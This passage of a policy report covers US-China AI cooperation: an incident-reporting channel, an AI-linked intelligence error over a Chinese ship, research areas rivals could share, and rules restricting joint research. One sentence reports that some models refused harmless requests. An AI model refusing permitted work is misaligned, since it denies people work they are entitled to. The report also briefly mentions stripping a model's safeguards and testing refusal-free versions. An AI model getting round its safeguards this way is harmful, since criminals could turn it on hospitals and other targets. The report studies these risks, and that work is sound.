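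The reverse case is harder in some ways. Suppose criminals in a third country download a Chinese company's open model, remove its safeguards and use it to attack hospitals in Ohio. The developer has no logs, because the model ran on the criminals' own machines, and may know less about the attack than the hospitals. Americans might call this an incident involving a Chinese model, and China could reply that it was an ordinary crime for which neither the company nor the government was responsible.

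This disagreement is already visible. On 20 November, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and said the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne. If American officials used the channel mainly to complain about such models, their Chinese counterparts would soon treat each alert as an accusation. But if "its own models" did not include open models after their release, the channel would miss many of the attacks that Washington worries about most.

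The channel would help less with deliberate attacks by a state, since no government will announce that its own hackers have used AI to enter a rival's power grid. A promise to report incidents is most credible for accidents that the other side is likely to notice anyway, because a government gains little by hiding them and a misunderstanding could be dangerous.

### The Chinese ship

The American military reportedly had its own near miss with China in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN reported on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report produced with the help of AI had indicated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The Americans did not board it.

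*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship* (reinheitsgebot, 2026), a post on a discussion site, reproduces part of CNN's text. One of the sources called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is one person's judgement of how China would have reacted, though a boarding during a regional war would have been dangerous.

Later accounts differ over whether AI or an analyst made the mistake. The repost's headline and Schuler (2026), in the shipping press article *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, attribute the mistake to an "AI error". The Straits Times reports that an analyst mistakenly identified the cargo as nuclear components. Both accounts could be true if the analyst relied on a faulty AI answer, but they suggest different remedies. A better model might have prevented an AI error,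 while an analyst's error calls for analysts to check model outputs and for commanders to ask how they were checked.

Nothing in these accounts shows that this scare produced the incident channel. CNN published its story just before the New York talks, but the publication cannot explain the dialogue itself. The presidents had agreed in May to hold AI talks, and by July the two sides were planning a session for September. American officials presumably knew about the ship months before CNN did, and it may have made some of them keener on a channel. Anthropic's Mythos model and the break-ins by American agents could have had the same effect.

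The case also shows a gap in what the governments have announced, because neither "SI incident" nor "AI incident" obviously covers it. A human analyst passed on a false report, and officers then made their own decisions. No model escaped, and no criminal misused one. The Americans could not have warned China while they still believed the report, and once they had corrected it, they may have seen no reason to tell a rival about an operation that never took place.

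If American sailors had boarded the ship, the urgent call would have been between the two militaries. According to Xinhua, the two armed forces agreed in Washington to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". China listed the agreement after the eight main results and separately from the AI channel. The two governments would still have to decide which line to use when a military crisis begins with an AI error, and whether officials on one line would inform those on the other.

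### Humans in military decisions

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. BigGo Finance reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. This is weak evidence, because BigGo Finance also wrote in the same report that they agreed to maintain the trade truce that expires in January, whereas Reuters, in the report carried by AsiaOne, wrote that the truce's fate seemed to depend on the Miami meeting.

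The more specific claim comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

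These sentences have different meanings. The first covers every military decision, including a ship's choice to shoot down an incoming missile. The second and third cover only major actions, so they would allow the ship to fire automatically. The third also covers only the launch of an operation, so an officer could order an attack by 500 drones and then let each drone pick its targets, which the second might forbid.

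All three versions go further than the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An understanding that also applied to conventional war would be a significant change, because both militaries use far more software there than in nuclear command. But it would be very hard to apply until the governments had settled several points:

- "Involved" could mean that a person approves each strike, can cancel it, or merely switched the system on that morning.
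- "Major" could refer to the number of weapons, the likely deaths, the target or the risk of a wider war.
- A "military decision" may or may not include a cyberattack, a blockade or an intelligence report that leads to one.
- "SI" could cover all software that selects targets, or only the most advanced models.

The status of the understanding is also unclear. Bessent said the presidents had "agreed", but he did not mention a signed document, a way to check compliance or a deadline for the armed forces to change their rules. As treasury secretary, he does not oversee the military, which would have to follow the rule.

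Bessent had a reason to make the agreement sound strong, since he presented it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. The evidence for the Lima agreement is better because both governments published the same phrase. Holding China to the Shenzhen understanding would require Chinese wording of similar scope, and the main question would be whether Beijing had accepted a rule about "any" military decision or only about major ones. Even identical wording would leave room for dispute, because American and Chinese experts had already found in their glossaries that they meant different things by human control.

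Bessent argued that competition would not weaken the understanding, because both countries agree that a person should be involved before a major operation starts. This is plausible for a decision to start a war, which no leader wants to leave to a machine. It is less plausible for fast exchanges of fire, where a military that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. Each side would then want proof that the other was also waiting for approval, which would be as hard to provide as proof of compliance with the Lima statement.

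Humans were involved throughout the ship incident, and the American forces would have met all three of Bessent's versions of the rule if they had boarded the vessel. Like the Lima statement, the Shenzhen understanding therefore does little about a machine that misleads the people in charge.

### The November session and Miami

By November, officials had announced essentially the same dialogue three times. China said in May that the presidents had agreed to hold it, the White House said in September that the two countries had established it, and Bessent said in November that they had launched it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The repetition makes progress look faster than it was. The New York session was the only AI session that either government had clearly described as part of this dialogue by then.

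The next session was supposed to take place in November. Bessent expected it to cover how to assess models before release and maintain human oversight. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the session was still due, and it is unclear whether it took place before the end of the month. The governments could count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as an "exchange", since the word is so loose, but that conversation would not have given technical officials time to agree on what counts as an incident or how to staff the channel.

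Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. The presidents met anyway and, by Bessent's account, reached their understanding on military AI. As in Lima, the chip dispute did not prevent an agreement that required neither side to give up technology. The dispute may be a bigger obstacle for the incident channel, which depends on officials sharing sensitive details every time something goes wrong.

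The fourth meeting was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expected the presidents to deal with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the future of the trade truce. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view", according to AsiaOne. If the truce failed, the trade delegations that had held the first AI session would have a much larger dispute to deal with.

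## Which areas of technical safety research rivals could share

The incident channel only requires each government to tell the other that something has gone wrong. In joint research, scientists share methods, data or access to models, and some of this could help a rival build more powerful AI.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for research where this danger is small. They chose four areas where countries had begun to cooperate or prominent supporters wanted them to: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They concluded that verification and protocols are better suited to cooperation between rivals than infrastructure and evaluations.

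The 22 researchers distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue an agreed goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on the same project. For example, American and Chinese laboratories could coordinate by reporting their test results in the same format, or collaborate by testing a model together, as the American and British safety institutes did with OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. Coordination usually requires each side to reveal much less.

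### How safety research can help a rival

Methods that make AI safer often also make it more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give answers that people rate more highly. This makes a chatbot less likely to explain how to build a bomb, and also better at ordinary work. The technique can teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as American values, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025).

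Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two risks from joint research that improves AI capabilities. It might advance the most capable models everywhere, which could be dangerous whoever owns them. It might also help one partner more than the other. An American official who cares mainly about staying ahead would worry more about sharing a technique that China lacks than about a joint discovery that is new to both countries.

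The third risk is that partners expose secrets about something other than AI. To estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack could do to a country's power grid, for example, researchers need to know where the grid is weak. The fourth risk is that a partner uses the project to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will run.

RAND also warns that safety improvements may lead a military to trust its AI more and use it in riskier ways, just as better "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage people to drive faster. In a few cases, discoveries about how models work internally have also inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of advanced chips, such as Chinese companies.

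RAND accepts that Chinese researchers are good enough to discover most of these techniques themselves, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up sharply. It therefore recommended in January 2025 that the United States avoid technical subjects and discuss matters such as incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form. But three months later, Bucknall and colleagues concluded that some technical research is safe enough to share.

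### The four research areas and their ratings

The ratings below describe how much risk each kind of cooperation would carry.

| Area | Advances AI capabilities everywhere | Gives a rival an advantage | Exposes other secrets | Gives a partner a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
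| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

**Verification** research develops ways to check claims about an AI system or the computers that run it. It includes mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification, audits whose results outsiders can confirm, measurements of how much computing power a developer has used, and ways to identify AI-generated media. It gets low ratings for the risk of advancing capabilities because a verifier usually confirms a claim the developer has already made. For example, checking a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model doesn't show anyone how to train a better model.

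Joint work on verification could expose sensitive information. Engineers designing a device to monitor AI chips may need to know how the chips work, and an inspector counting computers in a data centre may also see its security systems. A partner could also build in a backdoor that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software openly and paying outsiders to find flaws in it. They also see a benefit in working together, since each country is more likely to trust a method it helped design.

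**Protocols** are written procedures and standards. Researchers from both countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, compare companies' safety frameworks, set standards for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or review the published evidence on a risk. Protocols get the lowest rating on every risk because researchers would mostly be writing down what both sides already know.

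Gene editing is an encouraging example of how countries can align their rules without teaching each other the technology. After a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, China brought its rules closer to international standards, at least on paper, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026). Much work remains on AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

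However, protocols have political risks. Trade rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones, so a company that gets its own method into a standard gains an advantage. Bucknall and colleagues write that China has used standards from the UN's telecommunications agency in this way, though they consider such misuse exceptional. A standard for protecting model weights would also be awkward because the US government already accuses Chinese companies of taking American AI technology.

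**Infrastructure** means the computers and software that researchers use to study safety. Sharing testing software carries little risk, and Britain and Singapore have both released such tools. A shared computing centre would be much riskier, because the machines that run safety experiments can also train a harmful system. The partners might notice such misuse more easily on shared machines than on private ones, but they would have to reveal details of their existing facilities to build the centre.

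**Evaluations** measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Measuring an ability does not improve it, but testers look for ways to get a model's best performance, and developers can use those methods to improve their products. For example, instructing a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons also requires specialist knowledge that governments prefer to keep secret.

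Bucknall and colleagues do not think rivals should avoid evaluations or infrastructure altogether. No rating in the table is above moderate, so the differences between the areas are fairly small. The specific work partners do within an area can matter more than which area they choose.

### A cyberattack test and a reporting protocol compared

Suppose CAISI, the American testing centre, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory want to know whether a new American model can break into a company's network by itself. They could test the model together or agree on how each will report its own tests. Both projects concern the same danger but would reveal very different information.

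To help test an American model, the Chinese team would need access to it. The public version may refuse to carry out attacks, so testers often prefer a "helpful-only" version without these refusals, which shows what a criminal could do after bypassing the safeguards. The American developer would then be giving Chinese testers a more dangerous tool than ordinary customers get.

The two teams would also have to build a practice network with weaknesses for the model to find. If they used only published weaknesses, the model might remember the solutions from its training, but if they used unpublished ones, each side would reveal flaws it knew about, including some that its intelligence agencies might want to exploit. RAND points out that developers can also use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack.

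The teams would next have to decide how much effort to put into getting the model to succeed. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. Testers can raise that chance further with better prompts and tools. The test would underestimate the danger if the Americans held back their best methods, but the Chinese laboratory could use any methods they shared on Chinese models.

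Under a joint protocol, each team would test models in its own laboratory, and the teams would agree only on what a report must contain. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, gives a suitable list: the system's version, its environment, the task, the methods used to get its best performance, the definition of success, and the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk.

| What a partner might reveal | Joint cyberattack test | Joint reporting protocol |
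|---|---|---|
| The model | Access, perhaps without refusals | Its name and version |
| The tasks | The practice network and its weaknesses | A general description |
| Methods for getting its best performance | Prompts, tools and settings | The type of method and the number of attempts |
| The outcome | Scores and possibly working attacks | Nothing until the partners agree to exchange reports |

Such a protocol would be useful even if the countries never exchanged completed reports. If an American laboratory published a 30% success rate after one attempt per task and a Chinese laboratory published 30% after 20 attempts, readers could see that the American model was probably more capable. Laboratories could also use the form to report the political questions in Chinese safety tests separately.

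Either laboratory could fill in the protocol's form dishonestly. A joint test is better evidence because both teams see what the model does. Methods for confirming an audit's results could make the form more reliable, which is one reason to work on verification and protocols together.

Secure testing facilities could make joint evaluations less risky. Bengio and colleagues describe a "double-blind" arrangement in which the testers cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see exactly which tests they run. This would protect the weights and the practice network, but a rival could still learn from a high score how powerful the model was. The two countries would also need computers that both trusted to run the test.

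A joint cyber test would also be unequal, because China would gain more new access to models than the United States would. American testers can already download and examine many Chinese models without permission, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with models that American companies keep on their own servers. The risk ratings do not reflect this difference.

The planned incident channel resembles a protocol more than a test, because it needs no access to models.

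### How Cold War scientists limited what they disclosed

The best-known precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had such locks, and the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

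The United States did not help every country in this way. According to RAND, American officials feared that locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness, and a lack of earlier contact between experts also hindered cooperation with Pakistan and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises Jeffrey Ding's related finding that the more complex a safety technology is, the more closely rivals have to work together to transfer it, and the more they risk revealing.

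Other arrangements restricted what a visitor could see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The host could inspect the aircraft before take-off or provide one of its own. AI inspectors could work under similar limits, for example with a device that counts active chips but cannot read the data on them. But technical limits did not make the treaty politically secure, and both the United States and Russia have left it.

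The simplest way to protect sensitive work is to keep visitors out of certain buildings, as American nuclear laboratories did. In July 1978 Los Alamos received a 12-member Chinese delegation interested in nuclear physics, fusion and lasers. The laboratory designed nuclear weapons but also had research facilities outside its classified areas. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes another delegation's visit the next year to discuss solar and geothermal energy, when the two sides exchanged publications and the hosts kept sensitive facilities closed.

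These precautions did not ensure that each side knew who it was dealing with. One of the 1978 visitors, Yang Fujia, had links to China's weapons programme that few people knew about, even in China. In January 1979 the laboratory's director, Harold Agnew, dined in Washington with a physicist he knew as K.C. Wang, unaware that Wang had led the experimental work on China's bomb.

Information also flowed the other way when Yang later arranged for Agnew, by then a private citizen, to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Agnew told his hosts he was interested in geology, and they let him take home pieces of rock. He wanted them because American scientists needed to know how the ground there carried seismic waves, which helps them estimate the size of an explosion from far away. His hosts may not have realised how useful the rock was, and AI researchers could just as easily misjudge which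 details would help a rival.

Hecker thinks the exchanges were worthwhile. China developed a modern system of nuclear regulation and better protection for its nuclear materials. He also rejects the common American belief that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through imitation and theft. Hecker is well informed but not neutral, since he once directed Los Alamos and took part in such cooperation.

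Exchanges on nuclear safety are an imperfect guide to AI because many AI safety methods change how well a model works. A permissive action link, which locks a nuclear weapon against unauthorized use, does not make the weapon more powerful. A filter that checks a model's answers from outside is closer to such a lock. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* similarly proposes that the two countries discuss filters and usage restrictions, but not methods that require access to a model's inner workings.

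The two countries' relative positions have changed too. Hecker describes China in the 1970s as a latecomer to nuclear science and the United States as pre-eminent, so American scientists could teach Chinese scientists a great deal without making China an equal. In AI, China is close enough behind that one useful technique could matter. Governments controlled the nuclear laboratories, but private companies own most of the American AI models and methods, so an American official cannot simply decide to share them.

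AI training is harder to observe from outside than nuclear testing. Seismometers can detect a large nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a training run leaves no comparable signal. AI verification therefore depends more on access to a rival's buildings and equipment, where the rival keeps other secrets.

### Weaknesses in the ratings

The ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues explain their reasons but do not define how large a risk must be to count as "moderate", and they did not measure how much past projects leaked or improved a rival's models. Another group could reasonably rate evaluations lower or verification higher.

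The ranking also uses different assumptions for different areas. The ratings for protocols and verification assume that partners will avoid the sensitive parts, but the rating for evaluations is based partly on cyber and biological tests, which are the most sensitive. Comparing tests for false statements would carry close to minimal risk. A detailed protocol for testing whether a model could help make a pathogen might reveal as much as a joint evaluation would. The ranking is therefore a better guide to typical projects than to a particular proposal.

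None of the 22 researchers worked at a Chinese institution, and a Chinese official might rate verification quite differently. Counting the chips in a Chinese data centre could show whether the company running it had obtained chips restricted by American export controls. An American inspector might regard the count as a routine fact about AI, but the company would regard it as evidence that could bring new sanctions.

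The researchers acknowledge that the ratings also leave out benefits. Protocols may be safe partly because they have so little effect. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) warns of "performative compliance", in which organisations file detailed documents without the ability or intention to act on them. A risky project might be worth more than a safe one if it gave both countries a reliable way to detect a dangerous model.

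The four areas leave out two important subjects, alignment (the effort to make a model pursue the goals people intend) and interpretability. Safety and capability overlap most in these subjects, so they would probably get worse ratings. The paper gives scientists who mainly fear loss of control little guidance on the research that addresses it most directly.

Ratings can also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that new models increased the number of real-world weaknesses found in some critical software by over 1,000%. A cyber test that was mostly of academic interest in 2023 could now produce attacks that work on hospitals or banks. Other knowledge becomes less sensitive with time, as the prompt "think step by step" did once it was widely used. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* suggests delaying the release of sensitive information and giving some partners more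 access than others. This would let the two countries reconsider what to share as models improve, though neither could take back what it had already shared.

### What the 2026 research adds

The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites the 2025 paper to support its idea of "areas of mutual interest" but adds risk evaluations to verification and risk-management standards, although Bucknall and colleagues had found evaluations harder to share. The addition is reasonable for general testing methods, but the consensus provides no new ratings to justify it. Bucknall, Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both documents, so the consensus is not an independent endorsement of the paper.

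Researchers also disagree about whether rivals would share thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Bengio and colleagues think companies and governments may want to share these even with competitors. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* predicts that rivalry will make them less willing to do so. Each may be right about a different kind of threshold. Sharing a general rule, such as "a model should not enable a novice to make a nerve agent", reveals little, but sharing a precise test score may reveal what a government fears and how close its companies' models are to the threshold.

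Most of the new work concerns verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recommends methods for a US-China agreement that work without full trust, including tracking where chips are and having chips confirm remotely what software they run. But it also lists export and supply-chain controls, and describes the present American controls as a one-sided version of this approach. Chinese negotiators would hardly regard export controls as joint safety research, since they want Washington to remove them.

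Verification's risk rating was raised by the need to know about a rival's hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this problem. It proposes recording a fingerprint, or short digital summary, of all the data entering and leaving a group of AI computers, even when the two sides have no processor they both trust. The fingerprints would provide raw evidence of how the computers were used, but further checks would be needed to show whether that use broke an agreement. If the method works in practice, inspectors may need to learn less about the chips.

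A technically feasible way to verify or enforce an AI agreement could still fail because Beijing would not admit inspectors or a company refused to install the equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements by controlling chips, examines only whether these methods are technically feasible and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. It also covers only specialised AI chips.

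The risk also depends heavily on what the parties want to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research itself, including whistleblowers, sting operations and automated code reviews. Reviewing research code could reveal the methods a company most wants to protect. The "minimal" ratings for verification are therefore plausible for checking the amount of computing power, but much less so for checking what researchers have discovered.

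Some Chinese researchers are also interested in this work. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong calls on scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to treat verifiable safety as a "collective scientific endeavor" and to develop independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. Dong adds that verification cannot remove politics entirely, because people must still decide where to set red lines and where test data should come from.

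*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues, came out on 24 November 2026 and is the closest successor to the 2025 paper. It draws on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could and could not verify together. Siddiqui and Mindermann worked on both papers, but the new one also had Chinese co-authors such as Lu Chuanying, who has taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. The paper is a small example of the cooperation the earlier one recommended, though writing about verification reveals far less than building and testing the equipment.

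A more demanding model is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped the two governments agree on how to check compliance with a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo argues for similar ambition in AI and wants many more teams to design systems that can check specific claims. A comparable AI experiment would require each country to let the other's engineers measure a known task in a working data centre and try to deceive the equipment. The two countries could start with a small group of older chips and a harmless model, which would test the method without exposing their most valuable hardware.

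## Joint research in practice and the laws that restrict it

A joint verification experiment in a working data centre would be new, but Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries. Most of their joint work uses published methods and public models. It becomes legally difficult when a partner's employer is on an American restricted list, or when the partners want to share something that is not public.

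### How many papers the two countries write together

A rising share of American AI papers had Chinese co-authors, while the share of Chinese AI papers with American co-authors slipped slightly after 2017. These trends come from *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which covers 496,577 conference and journal papers published between 1990 and 2021. Both are possible because China's total output grew faster than the number of joint papers. For example, if joint papers rise from 100 to 120 a year while Chinese output doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the joint share of Chinese papers falls from 10% to 6%.

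Joint US-China AI publications increased about fourfold between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in the final year, according to Stanford University's 2023 AI Index, cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that the US-China partnership in AI peaked in 2019. The two findings are consistent if the share of joint papers peaked before their number did.

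*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons* links a fall in international machine-learning papers from 2020 to 2024 to fewer US-China papers, and attributes the decline to political tension. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) gives reason to doubt that politics is the whole explanation. Between 2018 and 2022, the internationally co-authored share of China's papers fell in all 20 subject categories examined, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If security rules were the main cause, the share should have fallen further in engineering than in psychology. Much of the decline probably reflects the growth of research within China, though politics may still matter more in AI than in other fields.

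Figures for AI safety are much rougher. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research group that tracks emerging technology, estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO trained a machine-learning model to pick out these articles, used a very broad definition of safety, and left out work published only in Chinese. About 30% of the articles had authors at American organisations and 12% had authors at Chinese ones. ETO does not give a total for articles with authors from both countries, but it can be at most about 5,400, the number with authors at Chinese organisations, and is probably much lower.

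Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers and stayed ahead, although most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. They counted a paper once for each foreign country involved, so a paper with Chinese and British co-authors appears twice. They left out the incomplete data for 2023 and 2024, so their count stops before most of the recent restrictions.

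### Two joint papers and a test without China

*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) is an example of joint work that needs no access to secret models. Jiaming Ji and colleagues at Peking University wrote it with co-authors at Carnegie Mellon, the University of Southern California and elsewhere. They reviewed published research and divided it into "forward" alignment (training a system to have the intended aims) and "backward" alignment (checking the trained system and governing its use).

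*TrustLLM* (2024) compared 16 language models, including Chinese ones such as Baidu's ERNIE, using more than 30 datasets to measure truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Lichao Sun of Lehigh University and Yue Huang worked on it with a large group of colleagues, some of them at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. Proprietary models generally did better than open ones, but some models refused even harmless requests.

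Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in China, shows how hard it is to classify joint research. A database that records where authors work would count *TrustLLM* as a joint paper, but one that records who owns the laboratory might not. Bucknall and colleagues cite the laboratory as the main example of US-China cooperation in the AI industry. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks and that developers around the world adopted.

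In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean government institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as a pilot for their international network, to which China does not belong. Anyone could already download the model, so Chinese testers could have taken part without gaining access to anything new. Their absence was therefore due more to politics than to the sensitivity of the test.

### Publishing, and the NeurIPS dispute

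Suppose an American professor wants to work with a colleague at Beihang University, a Beijing institution on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, to study how models deceive their testers. The simplest step is to publish, because American export regulations generally do not cover research and software that anyone can obtain without restriction. The professor can post a paper or a test online even though people at Beihang will read it.

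A dispute in March 2026 showed that conference organisers can easily misjudge these rules. On 23 March, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, published a handbook that linked to a US government database of sanctioned organisations, implying that it would reject papers from companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. NeurIPS later apologised, saying that the database covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow (NeurIPS, 2026), and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. According to The Wire China, the organisers had meant to apply only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

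NeurIPS reversed the policy after four days, but by then the China Association for Science and Technology had announced a boycott, as The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported. The association withdrew funding for scientists who wanted to attend and, even after NeurIPS apologized, still refused to count papers the conference accepted in 2026 as academic achievements. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit for fear of seeming "politically incorrect" at home.

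The Chinese penalty outlasted the American restriction, which disappeared within a week. No Chinese law forbids a safety researcher to present at the conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, but a young scientist who needs publications for promotion has a good reason to submit work elsewhere. The direct loss to safety research may be small, since researchers can still post their papers online. Trust is harder to restore because Chinese scientists now know that an American organisation can shut them out by mistake.

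### When the partner's institution is on a list

Working with a colleague at Beihang University is harder than publishing openly. UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, tells its researchers that the American lists of restricted institutions rest on different laws and carry different restrictions. The Entity List mainly requires a licence before anyone sends a listed institution goods, software or technology covered by export regulations. It does not forbid a conversation or a jointly written paper, but agencies that fund research can use the same lists to impose wider bans of their own.

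The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research, announced such a ban on 8 July 2026 and planned to start it on 1 October. It had previously judged collaborations case by case. Under the new policy, researchers may not use NSF money to work with listed institutions or their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* explains that a project's senior staff also may not accept research support from those institutions while the grant lasts, and that both they and their university must certify that they comply.

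The ban would affect most of the people in China an American safety researcher might want to work with. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* quotes a *Science* report that the lists name hundreds of leading Chinese universities, national laboratories and other institutions. Universities also have reason to interpret the ban broadly. The law firm Steptoe warns in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* that recipients could be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover several times its losses from those who make false statements to get federal money. A university lawyer who is unsure whether sharing test questions counts as "research in collaboration" will probably advise the professor to stop sharing them.

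In May 2026 the White House budget office, OMB, proposed a broader rule for federal grants. *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) reports that the draft would bar the use of federal funds for any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration" with covered foreign countries and entities, including foreign adversaries. According to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (Global Times, 2026), which cites The Washington Post, this would effectively extend to every agency a limit that has applied to NASA's work with China since 2011. The professor could look for a partner at an unlisted Chinese university under the NSF ban, but the OMB rule would bar the use of federal money for that work too.

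Neither policy is settled. OMB received nearly half a million comments, and about 88% of the 50,000 that The Washington Post sampled were negative. Congress temporarily blocked the rule, but the block expires on 11 December, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026). *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that in November the NSF dropped a plan to align its own grantmaking with the OMB proposal. It is unclear whether that decision affects the July ban on listed institutions.

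These funding rules affect safety research more directly than the other measures discussed here, because they can end a project whatever its subject. Private money might keep some projects going, but a professor who also holds an NSF grant would have to keep the privately funded work strictly separate from the NSF-funded work.

### Sharing a model, and the distillation charges

American and Chinese researchers studying a model that anyone can download can each run it in their own countries and compare results. If the model is unpublished, US regulations can treat sending its weights or technical details to Beijing as an export. Explaining controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in an American laboratory can also count as an export. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used these powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

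The developer also has to agree, and this became less likely on 8 September, when several US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and the agencies alleged that the companies had done this without permission. They also alleged that the Chinese government knew about it, according to China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations* (2026).

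China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The point about the technique is fair, but it doesn't answer the charge that Chinese companies took outputs without permission. Chinese developers who release models openly have often permitted distillation in advance. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies, but said China was still willing to discuss AI with the United States.

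The accusations had a limited effect on official talks, and the first AI session still took place in New York less than two weeks later. They could affect safety testing more. A thorough safety evaluation may send a model tens of thousands of questions and store every answer, which is also how distillation begins. An American company that sees this pattern from a Chinese laboratory cannot tell from the questions alone what the laboratory will do with the answers. The company could limit the number of questions or run the test itself and report only the scores, but the Chinese team would then have to trust the company's account.

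### Chips in other countries

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that closed some indirect routes to advanced American chips, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from an American law firm, describes two changes that bear on research:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, wherever the data centre is.
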